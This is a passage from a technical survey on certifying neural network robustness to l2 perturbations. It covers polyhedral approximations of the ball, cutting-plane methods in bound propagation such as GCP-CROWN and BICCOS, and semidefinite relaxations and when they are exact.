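facets. The argument is short. We may assume that every facet touches the ball, each at one point. For the polytope to stay within radius d, every direction must lie close enough to some touching point, meaning that the inner product of the two unit vectors is at least 1/d. The directions close enough to one touching point form a cap that covers at most e^(−n/(2d²)) of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere takes at least e^(n/(2d²)) caps.

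For n = 100 and d = 2, the bound is about 270,000 facets. For d = 1.1, it is about 9 × 10¹⁷. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 inputs, and the corners of the box around a ball in that space are 28 times the ball's radius from its center. By the same formula, a polytope with a million facets that contains the ball must still have a point at least 5.3 times the radius from the center. The rate in this bound is close to the best possible. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (2026) notes that N vertices can approximate any symmetric convex body to within a factor of about √(n/log N), and by duality the same holds for facets.

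### Extra variables change the count

These counts apply only to inequalities in the original variables. A polyhedron with extra variables can have few facets even when its projection onto the original space has exponentially many. Vielma and colleagues give the example of proving that a ball contains no integer point, where the ball is centred at (½, …, ½) and its radius is just too small to reach the corners of the unit cube. With inequalities in x alone, the proof needs at least 2ⁿ of them. With n extra variables sⱼ, 2n + 1 are enough, two for each constraint sⱼ ≥ |xⱼ − ½| and one for Σsⱼ ≤ √(n(n − 1))/2.

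*On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2001) gives a compact description of the whole ball that is accurate in every direction. The construction has two parts.

The first part breaks one large norm into small ones. To express ‖y‖₂ ≤ t for four coordinates, introduce s₁ and s₂ and require

√(y₁² + y₂²) ≤ s₁, √(y₃² + y₄²) ≤ s₂, √(s₁² + s₂²) ≤ t.

With more coordinates, the pairing continues through more levels. A norm of k coordinates becomes k − 1 constraints, each on the length of a two-dimensional vector.

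The second part approximates each planar constraint by folding. Taking absolute values moves the vector into the first quadrant. The first fold rotates it clockwise by 45° and reflects it upwards if it falls below the horizontal axis, which leaves it between 0° and 45°. Each later fold does the same with half the previous angle. After enough folds, the vector lies almost along the axis, so its horizontal coordinate nearly equals its length and can be bounded by a linear inequality. Each fold adds one equation and two inequalities but doubles the number of sides of the polygon that approximates the circle. Nine folds describe a regular 1,024-sided polygon with 24 inequalities and nine equations, and its corners lie about 0.0005% outside the circle.

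The total size grows in proportion to k ln(2/ε), where 1 + ε is the factor by which the approximation may exceed the ball. For 1,024 coordinates and ε = 0.001, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski count about 5,800 extra variables and 13,600 linear constraints. They also prove that the size of any polyhedral description must grow at least in proportion to k ln(1/ε).

The construction is practical enough that the open-source solver SCIP included it up to version 7, according to *An Unconditional Lower Bound for the Active-Set Method in Almost-Linear Programming* (2025). But Vielma and colleagues point out that the user must fix the accuracy in advance and rebuild the whole description to improve it. They prefer looser descriptions that a solver can refine as it runs. The coefficients are also irrational, which matters for a proof that must hold despite rounding errors, although *Rational Polyhedral Outer-Approximations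 of the Second-Order Cone* (2019) gives a rational version of the same size.

Bondar and Vavasis (2026) prove in *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation* that a standard measure of how badly the constraint matrix is scaled grows exponentially with the number of folds, even after the best rescaling of the variables. For the 1,024-sided polygon, it is at least 326. The measure appears in running-time guarantees for certain linear programming algorithms, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that a solver will perform poorly in practice.

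### What the counts mean for a verifier

Linear cuts may still work well against l2 adversaries despite Ball's theorem, which concerns polytopes that must be accurate in every direction. A verifier has a limited number of objectives, one for each wrong class and two for each hidden neuron whose interval it tightens. A few well-chosen tangents may be enough for each objective. Finding them is harder in a deep network, because the weights on a layer's activations depend on the bounds the verifier chooses for later layers, and those bounds change as it tunes its slopes.

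A verifier's relaxation also already has extra variables, the activations. In the −Σ|xᵢ| example, the relaxation contains the constraints aᵢ ≥ xᵢ, bᵢ ≥ −xᵢ, aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≥ 0. The single cut Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ) ≤ √n therefore imposes all 2ⁿ inequalities of the form ±x₁ ± … ± xₙ ≤ √n on the inputs.

The Ben-Tal–Nemirovski construction helps only if it describes a constraint on the activations, such as ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1, and someone must first prove that constraint valid. Using the construction to describe the input ball would gain nothing, since bound propagation already minimises over that ball exactly. In the unit-ball example with n = 100, approximating the activation constraint with ε = 0.001 would give a bound of at least −10.01. However, the construction's auxiliary variables are not neurons, so they do not fit the form of cut that Zhang and colleagues' bound propagation accepts.

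Keeping the constraint curved is simpler. Suppose the objective is −wᵀa with nonnegative weights w, and give the constraint ‖a‖₂² ≤ 1 a multiplier λ/2, with λ > 0. Every allowed a satisfies

−wᵀa ≥ −wᵀa + (λ/2)(‖a‖₂² − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at a = w/λ, where it equals −‖w‖₂²/(2λ) − λ/2. This is a valid bound for every λ > 0, and the best choice, λ = ‖w‖₂, gives the exact minimum, −‖w‖₂. For the weights (2, 1), the bound is −√5. The verifier only has to tune λ, whatever the dimension, and does not need to choose a tangent.

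## How are linear cuts used in bound propagation, and do they help against l2 adversaries?

With multipliers, linear cuts take little computation to use, as do curved constraints. β-CROWN uses multipliers for the simplest kind of cut, the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 that defines each case of a split. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, handles any linear inequality over the neurons of any layers without a linear programming solver.

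### The mixed-integer formulation

The cuts come from writing certification as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an l2 adversary, the program minimises the margin over the ball, subject to the network's linear layers. Each unstable neuron adds the constraints from the previous section that link z, a and the indicator δ. Neurons that are always on or always off need no indicator.

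The minimum of this program is the exact minimum margin. With a box in place of the ball, every constraint is linear except the whole-number condition. The ball adds one quadratic constraint.

Earlier bound propagation methods relax δ and then eliminate it, which leaves the triangle relaxation. GCP-CROWN keeps δ because many useful cuts restrict which neurons can be on together. For example, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 means that neurons 1 and 2 are never both on.

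### How a cut changes the backward pass

Each cut i has a weighted sum of pre-activations, activations and indicators on its left side and a constant dᵢ on its right. It gets a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0, and the verifier adds βᵢ times the left side minus dᵢ to the margin. As with the split conditions in β-CROWN, this can only lower the margin, so any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues derive the procedure from the dual of the linear program, but one can also read it as ordinary bound propagation on this longer expression:

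1. Start from the margin plus all the cut terms. The constants contribute −Σβᵢdᵢ.
2. At each hidden layer, working backwards, add up the weights on each neuron's variables. Call them A for the activation a, P for the pre-activation z and R for the indicator δ. A comes from the later layers and the cuts, while P and R come from the cuts alone.
3. If the neuron is always on, put z in place of a, so that z has weight A + P. If it is always off, a = 0 and z keeps only the weight P.
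4. If the neuron is unstable and A ≥ 0, use the lower line αz as before. The indicator term is at least min(R, 0), so add that constant.
5. If the neuron is unstable and A < 0, write C = −A and combine the two upper constraints, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), so that δ cancels. The result is

   −Ca + Rδ ≥ −π(z − l), where π = (uC − R)/(u − l).

6. At the input, minimise gᵀx + h over the allowed set.

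The formula for π applies when R lies between lC and uC. Outside that range, π stays at 0 or C, and the verifier sets the leftover δ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the lower value.

Without cuts, R = 0, and step 5 gives the top line of the triangle. A weight on the indicator tilts that line. Its value stays 0 at z = l, where the neuron is off, but becomes R − Cu at z = u, where the neuron is on.

For example, let x range over the unit disc, let z₁ = x₁ − 0.8 and z₂ = x₂ − 0.8, and let the margin be 0.3 − a₁ − a₂. Each pre-activation ranges over [−1.8, 0.2], so both neurons are unstable. Both are active only if x₁ and x₂ exceed 0.8, but then x has length above 1.13 and lies outside the disc. The cut δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 is therefore valid on the disc. The true minimum margin is 0.1, at x = (1, 0).

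With multiplier β, each neuron has C = 1 and R = β, so π = (0.2 − β)/2 as long as β ≤ 0.2. The backward pass gives

margin ≥ 0.3 − β − 2π − π(x₁ + x₂),

and the minimum over the disc is 0.3 − β − 2π − √2π.

| Multiplier β | π | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

The verifier cannot certify this network without the cut, but adding the cut with multiplier β = 0.2 makes the bound exact. A multiplier that is too large gives a poor but valid bound.

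In practice, the verifier tunes α and β together by gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps per bound. They note that even the best α and β may not reach the exact optimum of the linear program with cuts, because the formula for π handles each neuron separately and leaves out the effect on earlier layers. One could tune π as well, but that would add variables.

### From the box to the ball

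Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for an l∞ box. For an l2 ball, only the last step changes, where ρ‖g‖₂ replaces ρ‖g‖₁. In the example with β = 0.1, the vector g is (−0.05, −0.05), so the subtracted term is 0.071 for the ball and 0.1 for the box.

The printed theorem has two small errors that matter for implementation. It puts x₀ inside the norm, and it has a plus sign before R in the formula for π, although the supporting lemma gives a minus. Zhou and colleagues correct both when they restate the theorem.

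Plain α-CROWN already uses the l2 norm in its last step, so changing the norm doesn't remove the looseness described earlier. GCP-CROWN can bring the ball's shape into the hidden layers only through cuts that were derived using the ball. In the example, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 is such a cut. It is false on the square around the disc, where x = (1, 1) switches on both neurons and the margin is −0.1. In the unit-ball example with 100 neurons, the cut Σaᵢ ≤ 10 is also derived using the ball. With multiplier 1, it cancels the objective −Σaᵢ and leaves the exact bound, −10.

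### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

A verifier also needs a way to find good cuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that general-purpose integer-programming solvers could quickly settle some properties on which the best neural network verifiers ran out of time. The solvers produced strong cuts before branching and then needed few branches, but they computed each bound slowly. On one small image classifier in the oval20 benchmark, a solver given tight intervals explored about 8,500 branches per property, compared with 208,000 for β-CROWN, yet took almost three times as long.

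GCP-CROWN therefore runs the commercial solver CPLEX on the CPU, with branching switched off so that it only generates cuts, while bound propagation and branching run on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues chose CPLEX because its competitor Gurobi, which is usually faster on these problems, cannot export its cuts. They run a separate solver process for each wrong class, and the verifier collects any new cuts at each round of branching. Until the first cuts arrive, GCP-CROWN is identical to β-CROWN.

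CPLEX derives every cut from the problem before any splits, so the cuts hold in all branches. The cuts also get stronger as the solver runs, so the verifier starts with the branches and wrong classes closest to being verified and leaves the hard ones for later, when better cuts are available. On the same oval20 classifier, GCP-CROWN averaged 4 seconds and about 2,600 branches per property, compared with 118 seconds for β-CROWN.

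These results are for l∞ boxes, as are those for 39 hard properties from a related benchmark, oval21. CPLEX generated 65,647 cuts for these properties, an average of 1,683 each. Every cut contained at least one indicator, so methods limited to z and a could not have used any of them. Over 99% combined variables from several layers, so methods limited to one layer could not have used those. Over 99% also involved an input variable. The general form of a cut has no input term, but including one is simple, because its weight times the multiplier is added to g before the last step.

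Before any branching, the cuts raised the average α-CROWN bound on the hard properties by 0.51, from −2.54, which was enough to verify only four of the 39. The large savings came from slightly better bounds in every branch.

The solver is also the bottleneck, because as networks grow, it may not return any cuts before time runs out. On two benchmarks whose networks have 14 to 32 million parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that GCP-CROWN verified 119 and 134 properties, while β-CROWN verified 119 and 135.

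### Cuts from verified branches

BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, turns verified branches into cuts. If a branch had a set S₊ of neurons on and a set S₋ off, the cut is

Σ_{S₊} δ − Σ_{S₋} δ ≤ |S₊| − 1.

With neurons 1 and 3 off, this is the cut from the previous section, δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

This cut is useless in the search tree that produced it. Suppose the verifier split neuron 1, then split neuron 3 in the branch where neuron 1 was off, and verified the branch with both off. In the remaining branches, either neuron 1 or neuron 3 is on, so the cut already holds and doesn't tighten the bounds. Zhou and colleagues deal with this in two ways.

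One way BICCOS strengthens a cut is by dropping neurons. The proof for a branch with ten splits may need only three of them, and a cut with three indicators excludes far more combinations than one with ten. BICCOS scores each split by how much it raised the bound when the verifier made it. It keeps every neuron whose split has a positive multiplier, drops the lowest-scoring share of the rest, and tries to verify the branch again. If that succeeds, it records the shorter cut and repeats the process. It can also merge cuts. For example, δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 and δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0 add up to 2δ₁ ≤ 1, and since δ₁ is a whole number, it must be 0. The verifier explores its tree breadth-first because branches near the root have few splits and so give short cuts.

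The other remedy is to grow several shallow trees before the main search, each with different splits, and to share cuts among them. The two-neuron network from the first section shows why this can work. Lowering the constant in its margin from 8.2 to 8.05 makes the true minimum 0.05 and the best α-CROWN bound −0.05. A tree that splits neuron 1 still gets −0.05 in both cases. Splitting neuron 2 instead gives a lower bound of 8.05 when that neuron is off, which yields the cut δ₂ ≥ 1. In the first tree, this cut forces a₂ = z₂ and raises the bound to 0.05 in both cases.

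After a short time limit, BICCOS keeps the tree it expanded most often and discards the others. In an ablation by Zhou and colleagues, adding this multi-tree search raised verified accuracy by half a point on two of ten benchmarks and lowered it on four, which gives little support to their claim that it significantly improves performance. There is better evidence for the inferred cuts. On the two benchmarks of large networks, BICCOS verified 125 and 140 properties, five or six more than either of the other methods.

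Using these cuts required a change to GCP-CROWN's backward pass, because the original theorem did not cover indicators that a split had already fixed. Zhou and colleagues treat a fixed δ as a constant, 1 or 0, and give its neuron a split multiplier as in β-CROWN, so all branches can share one list of cuts.

### Why an inferred cut can respect the ball

The proof of an inequality such as δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 may use the Euclidean norm even though the inequality doesn't contain it. In the disc example, the margin is 0.3 − a₁ − a₂. In the branch with both neurons on, a₁ = z₁ and a₂ = z₂, so the margin is 1.9 − x₁ − x₂. On the disc this is at least 1.9 − √2 ≈ 0.486, so the branch is verified and BICCOS infers δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. On the square the margin can fall to −0.1, so the verifier could not prove the branch safe and would infer no cut.

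The cut is safe to use because the verifier proved its branch for every input in the ball. The proof uses the ball twice, in the first layer's intervals and in the term ρ‖g‖₂ at the end. The verifier can then use the result in other branches as a constraint on which neurons can be on or off. The cut also holds for any smaller ball inside the original, but a larger radius needs a new proof.

However, an indicator records only whether a neuron is on, and much of what the ball rules out concerns how large the activations are. Take the margin 20 − Σaᵢ over the unit ball with 100 neurons, where the true minimum is 10. Every combination of on and off states occurs somewhere in this ball, so a cut on the indicators can come only from a branch that bound propagation has verified. The easiest branches have their split neurons off. With m neurons still unsplit, the bound is then

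20 − (m + √m)/2,

which is positive only if m is at most 34. The verifier must therefore split at least 66 neurons before it closes its first branch, and the resulting cut says only that at least one of those 66 is on. Dropping neurons cannot shorten it below 66, since the shorter branch would no longer verify. The cut Σaᵢ ≤ 10 proves the whole result in one step, but BICCOS cannot infer it, because its cuts contain only indicators.

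### Do the solver's cuts respect the ball?

Two papers by Chiu and colleagues seem to disagree about generating cuts for l2 perturbations. For the 2025 *SDP-CROWN* experiments, they added the l2 constraint to the solver's problem so that its cuts would account for the l2 ball. In their 2026 paper on affine images, they keep BICCOS in the comparison but leave out GCP-CROWN, saying that its cut generation "cannot generate proper cuts" for l2 perturbations.

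Neither paper reconciles the two statements. The later paper's appendices add nothing to that one sentence, and the earlier paper's hyperparameter settings include a 300-second limit for branch and bound but no settings for cut generation. The code that produced the cuts might show the cause.

"Proper" could mean several things here, with different consequences for the 2025 results:

- **The cuts are valid but ignore the ball.** The solver may accept the quadratic constraint and still derive its cuts from the linear ones. Such cuts hold on a larger set that contains the ball, so the certificates remain sound. They would not, however, test what cuts based on the ball can achieve.
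- **The solver produces few cuts or none.** A quadratic constraint may slow it down or disable some of its cut routines. GCP-CROWN would then behave like β-CROWN, and in 2025 the two did verify exactly the same share of images on four of the nine networks.
- **The cuts are invalid.** Some of the certificates could then be wrong. None of GCP-CROWN's results exceeded the PGD upper bound, but this is weak reassurance, because they were all well below it.

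One result suggests that the solver produced at least some useful cuts in 2025. On the smallest network, a digit classifier with fewer than 1,000 neurons, GCP-CROWN verified 41% of images in 173 seconds on average, while β-CROWN verified 36% in 302 seconds. This doesn't show that the cuts used the ball, because cuts that hold on the whole box can also speed up the search.

Keeping BICCOS in the later comparison makes sense if the solver is the only problem, since BICCOS can infer cuts from branches proved over the ball without a solver. But in its default mode, BICCOS can also add solver cuts on networks small enough for the solver to handle, and the 2025 paper describes both methods as taking cuts from a solver.

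The disagreement matters little in practice, because neither method gains much on l2 balls. In the later comparison, BICCOS was at most 1.5 percentage points ahead of β-CROWN on any of the 14 networks. On one of these, CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS added 3.5 points to β-CROWN's verified accuracy against l∞ changes, almost closing the gap to the PGD upper bound, but only 1 point against l2 changes, where a gap of 50 points remained.

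## How does a semidefinite relaxation represent the ball, and when is it exact?

A semidefinite relaxation treats the squares and products of the network's values as separate variables. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum of squares, so the l2 ball becomes one linear constraint on the values and their squares. A verifier that relies on linear cuts must instead search for them, and the cuts found this way have brought little improvement on l2 balls.

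### From the ReLU to a lifted matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced the relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth. They start from the exact quadratic description of the ReLU that appeared earlier among the nonconvex cuts:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, put the number 1, the inputs and the activations into one list, v = (1, x, a), and form the matrix M = vvᵀ of all their products. Its first row is v itself. The remaining entries form three blocks: X for products of two inputs, Y for an input times an activation, and A for products of two activations. In these variables the quadratic constraints become linear:

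- **ReLU:** aᵢ² = aᵢzᵢ becomes Aᵢᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼYⱼᵢ + bᵢaᵢ.
- **Ball:** ‖x − x₀‖₂² ≤ ρ² becomes Σⱼ Xⱼⱼ − 2x₀ᵀx + ‖x₀‖₂² ≤ ρ².

The relaxation represents the ball with a single linear inequality, whatever the dimension. Raghunathan and colleagues ran their experiments on l∞ boxes, but they point out that handling a different adversary requires changing only the input constraint.

The only remaining difficulty is the constraint M = vvᵀ. It holds exactly when M has a 1 in its top-left corner, has rank one, and is positive semidefinite (wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w). Only the rank condition is nonconvex. Dropping it leaves a convex problem, called a semidefinite program, whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin. If the solution still has rank one, the bound equals the true minimum, and the first row of M contains the worst input. For deeper networks, v also includes the activations of the later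 layers.

### What the matrix records about pairs of neurons

In a positive semidefinite matrix, the square of any entry is at most the product of the two diagonal entries in its row and column. This is enough to solve the unit-ball example, where aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) and the objective is −Σaᵢ:

1. The ReLU constraint says Aᵢᵢ = Yᵢᵢ.
2. Positive semidefiniteness gives Yᵢᵢ² ≤ XᵢᵢAᵢᵢ, so Aᵢᵢ ≤ Xᵢᵢ.
3. The ball constraint says ΣXᵢᵢ ≤ 1, so ΣAᵢᵢ ≤ 1.
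4. Positive semidefiniteness also gives aᵢ² ≤ Aᵢᵢ, so ‖a‖₂ ≤ 1.

The last line is the quadratic cut from the earlier section, which the relaxation already implies. For n = 100, the bound is therefore −10, the true minimum, whereas the triangles gave −55. The relaxation is also exact for the objective −Σ|xᵢ|, for which the quadratic cut alone gave a bound of −14.1.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the coupling with two neurons, a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the aim of making a₁ + a₂ as large as possible. For a fixed input, the triangles let each activation vary independently. The matrix does not, because both neurons share the entries for x₁ and x₂. Working the example out for a box and a ball, both of radius ε around the origin, gives these maxima:

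| Allowed inputs | Triangles | Semidefinite relaxation | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3ε | 2.41ε | 2ε |
| Ball | 2.41ε | 2ε | 2ε |

The gap can grow with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues considered m neurons and d inputs, with each weight drawn at random from −1 and +1 and each input between −1 and 1. Under the triangle relaxation, the maximum sum of the activations is at least md/2. Under the semidefinite relaxation, it is with high probability at most a constant times m√d + d√m, which is smaller by a factor of order √d when m = d. Their proof uses the box only to limit the length of x, so it also works for a ball of radius ρ around the origin. In that case, the semidefinite relaxation's maximum for cᵀa is at most ρ‖W‖₂‖c‖₂, where ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

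### The ball constraint holds only on average

Without the rank condition, M need not come from a single input. Its entries can be averages over a weighted collection of points (x, a), with average values in the first row and average products elsewhere. The lifted ball constraint then limits only the average squared distance from x₀, so individual points may lie outside the ball.

One neuron is enough to show the damage. Let a = ReLU(x), x₀ = −0.8 and ρ = 1, so that x ranges over [−1.8, 0.2] and the largest activation is 0.2. Now mix two points:

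- x = 0.8 and a = 0.8, with weight 0.39
- x = −0.8 and a = 0, with weight 0.61

Both are correct evaluations of the ReLU. The first input is 1.6 from the centre, but the average squared distance is 0.39 × 1.6² = 1, so the mixture satisfies the constraint. Its average activation is 0.3125. In general, for a centre m < 0 and a radius ρ below 2|m|, the relaxation allows activations up to ρ²/(4|m|), while the true maximum is max(0, ρ − |m|). With m = −0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the neuron is always off, but the relaxation allows an activation of 0.15.

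The triangle is exact here, since its upper line ends at 0.2. Raghunathan and colleagues also observe that the triangle is tighter for one ReLU in isolation, and that the semidefinite relaxation gains its advantage when several neurons interact. Verifiers therefore usually add each neuron's interval to the semidefinite relaxation as a constraint.

In *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) trace the looseness to the same cause. A semidefinite program imposes its constraints on a sum of factors, and the individual factors may violate them. They give an exact convex formulation for inputs bounded by flat faces, but it requires M to split into factors with no negative entries. That condition is intractable, so semidefinite programs replace it with weaker ones.

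The position of the centre matters in this example. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that the relaxation is exact for a single neuron whenever the pre-activation at the centre is at least 0. They also state a theorem that it is exact for a whole layer over a ball, without any condition on the centre. The example above contradicts this theorem, since a single neuron is a layer. The proof treats certain coefficients as fixed, although they depend on the solution.

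Both neurons of the small network from the first section have positive pre-activations at the centre of the ball. For this network, the semidefinite relaxation gives the true minimum margin, 0.2, while the best bound from triangles is 0.1.

### Vectors in place of numbers

Richard Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, worked out a geometric test for exactness. His theorems concern a modified attack problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that brings the network's output close to a chosen target t:

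minimise ‖x − x₀‖₂ subject to ‖f(x) − t‖₂ ≤ τ.

Here f(x) is the last layer of activations and τ is a tolerance around the target, unrelated to the input radius ρ. Zhang calls this the least-squares restriction of the attack problem.

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. For one neuron, with a = ReLU(x), the vectors are a unit vector e, a vector p for the input and a vector q for the activation. The numbers x and a are the coordinates of p and q along e. The other inner products are X = ‖p‖₂², Y = pᵀq and A = ‖q‖₂². The relaxation replaces the numbers x and a with vectors that can point in any direction. M has rank one exactly when p and q both lie along e, which Zhang calls collinearity.

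The argument then has three steps.

1. **The ReLU becomes a spherical cap.** The constraint A ≤ Y puts q inside the sphere that has the segment from 0 to p as a diameter. The constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x cut off the lower part of that sphere. The highest point of the cap has coordinate (x + ‖p‖₂)/2 along e. This equals ReLU(x) if p lies along e, and exceeds it otherwise.
2. **The target becomes a hyperbola.** Some q in the cap must lie within τ of the point te. When te is above the cap, this requires ‖p − 2te‖₂ − ‖p‖₂ ≤ 2τ. A limit on the difference between the distances to two fixed points describes a region bounded by a hyperbola.
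3. **The bound is a distance to that region.** The relaxation looks for the allowed p nearest to x₀e. If the nearest point lies on the hyperbola's axis, the vectors are collinear and the relaxation is exact. If it lies to one side, the relaxation is loose.

Suppose t > τ > 0 and x₀ is below t − τ. The true solution is x = t − τ, which is the tip of the hyperbola. But the curve bends towards x₀e, so if x₀e is far enough away, the sides of the curve are nearer to it than the tip is. The tip is the nearest point when t − x₀ < t²/τ.

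Zhang's theorem for one neuron covers the remaining cases too. The relaxation is exact if and only if τ ≥ |t| or

τ < t / (1 − min{0, x₀/t}).

With target t = 1, the relaxation is therefore loose if and only if x₀ ≤ 0 and

1/(1 + |x₀|) ≤ τ < 1.

This band is empty for a centre at 0 and widens as the centre moves down. With x₀ = −1, it runs from 0.5 to 1. The input must then reach 1 − τ, which is 2 − τ from the centre, while the relaxation gives a distance of √(3(1 − τ²)) inside the band.

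| Tolerance τ | True distance | Distance in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem classifies the lower end of the band as loose, although the two distances still agree there. At the upper end, the true distance jumps to 0 when τ reaches 1, because the output 0 is then close enough to the target and the input need not move. The relaxed distance falls to 0 continuously, so it must be far too low just before the jump.

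### One layer

For a layer ReLU(Wx) with a vector of targets t, Zhang gives two conditions, either of which is enough for exactness. One is that the centre already satisfies the output constraint, so that the smallest change is 0. The other applies when every target activation is positive. Let t_min be the smallest of them and let κ = ‖W‖₂²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞, where the last norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. The relaxation is exact if

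τ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx₀ − t is smaller in size than t_min²/(2τκ).

The number κ is at least 1 and grows when neurons have similar weights. If the weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, κ = 1. In that case, if all targets equal 1 and τ = 0.2, the relaxation is exact as long as each pre-activation at the centre is within 2.5 of its target.

These conditions are restrictive, since the inverse of WWᵀ exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs, and the target must have every neuron switched on. But they are sufficient, not necessary, and in Zhang's experiments the relaxation was exact more often than they guarantee. He tested the first layer of a convolutional digit classifier, using one image as the centre and the layer's output on another image as the target, and repeated this 1,000 times at each of a range of tolerances. The solution had rank one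 every time, apart from numerical trouble at very small and very large tolerances.

### Why several layers break exactness

With two or more layers of the same classifier, the solution never had rank one. The simplest two-layer network shows why. Since ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), adding a second layer with one neuron leaves the true problem unchanged but changes the relaxation. With one layer, the activation vector q has to lie in a ball of radius τ around te. With two layers, that constraint applies to the second activation vector, and the first only has to lie in the hyperbolic region from step 2.

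Take x₀ = −1, t = 1 and τ = 0.4, where the one-layer relaxation gives the correct distance, 1.6. Let q be the first activation vector and θ its angle to e. The nearest input vector is then at distance

‖q‖₂ + cos θ

from the centre. Tilting q away from e lowers the cosine. If q must stay in the ball, tilting it also lengthens it by enough to cancel the saving. In the hyperbolic region it lengthens too slowly, and the minimum drops to 2√(1 − τ²) − τ = 1.43. For this centre, the two-layer relaxation is loose at every tolerance between 0 and 1.

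Zhang proves exactness for several layers only in the trivial case where the centre already meets the target. The bounds for deep networks can still be useful. Raghunathan and colleagues proved an error of at most 18% under l∞ changes of 0.1 for an adversarially trained digit classifier with three hidden layers. The PGD attack caused 9% error on the same network, and the triangle relaxation gave no useful bound. Their semidefinite relaxation included interval constraints on the hidden neurons.

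### From the least-squares problem to certification

A real attacker has no particular target output and only wants the margin to be at most 0. The last-layer inputs that achieve this form a half-space, which is the limit of ever larger balls. The real attack problem is therefore the limit of the least-squares problem as τ grows to infinity and the target recedes at the same rate. A lower bound on its solution certifies every radius below that bound.

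The relaxation may not stay exact in this limit. Zhang's nontrivial condition for one layer requires τ to be less than a quarter of the smallest target activation, which rules out large τ. He also shows that if the relaxation of the real problem is exact, so is the least-squares version in the limit, but the converse can fail. Looseness in the limit therefore implies looseness in the real problem. In an example with a single layer of 50 neurons, the least-squares relaxation was tight for tolerances from 0.07 to 0.4, loose from 0.4 to 60, and tight or nearly tight above 60.

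### The cost of the matrix

With n inputs and hidden neurons in total, M has about n² entries, and the positive semidefinite condition constrains them all jointly. Even a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons needs a matrix of about a million entries. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) puts this near the limit of the general-purpose solver MOSEK, whose running time can grow like n⁶ in the worst case. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

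Chiu and colleagues give a lower estimate, roughly n³, for the methods that verifiers have used, but doubling the network's size still multiplies the running time by about eight. They consider semidefinite relaxations computationally impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and hardware acceleration.

In a deep network, products between distant layers appear in no constraint, so one can replace the matrix M with a smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers without changing the bound. Zhang uses this form, although a wide layer still produces a large matrix.

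Low-rank solvers shrink the problem further. Chiu and Zhang use a technique due to Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro, writing M = UUᵀ, where U has only r columns. Any such M is automatically positive semidefinite, and the number of variables falls from about n²/2 to about nr. Each neuron's vector then has r coordinates. Setting r = 1 gives the original problem, and r = n + 1 gives the full semidefinite relaxation. Between these values, the bound never rises as r grows.

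The drawback is that the problem in U is nonconvex, so the value from a local solver, like that from an attack, proves nothing. Chiu and Zhang avoid this by taking the certificate from the multipliers:

1. Solve the problem for a small r with a standard local solver, and keep the multipliers it returns for the constraints.
2. Set to zero any multiplier that should be nonnegative and isn't, and combine the multipliers and the network's weights into a matrix S.
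3. Compute the bound z₀ + R² min{0, λ_min(S)}. Here z₀ is the multiplier on the condition that the corner entry equals 1, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, and R² is an upper limit on the sum of M's diagonal entries.
4. If λ_min is well below 0, add a column to U, use the corresponding eigenvector to start the solver in a better direction, and repeat.

The bound in step 3 is valid for any multipliers with the right signs, so a poor local solution makes it looser but not invalid. In their experience, r = 10 was enough to shrink the gap to about 10⁻⁸. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker, because it assumes that the solver does not stop exactly at the kink of a ReLU, and it may need r to grow like √n, which would lose much of the saving. On three digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the basic version took 20 to 30 seconds per image on a laptop, and a version with tighter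 intervals came close to the PGD upper bound at small radii.

Even the low-rank factor is unnecessary for a single layer in which each neuron takes one input, as in the unit-ball example. The constraints then involve only squares and the product of each activation with its own input. Chiu and colleagues write the relaxation with one 3-by-3 matrix per neuron, linked only by the ball constraint, and start from this form to derive their bound for fast verifiers.

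## Which quadratic and conic cuts tighten these relaxations further?

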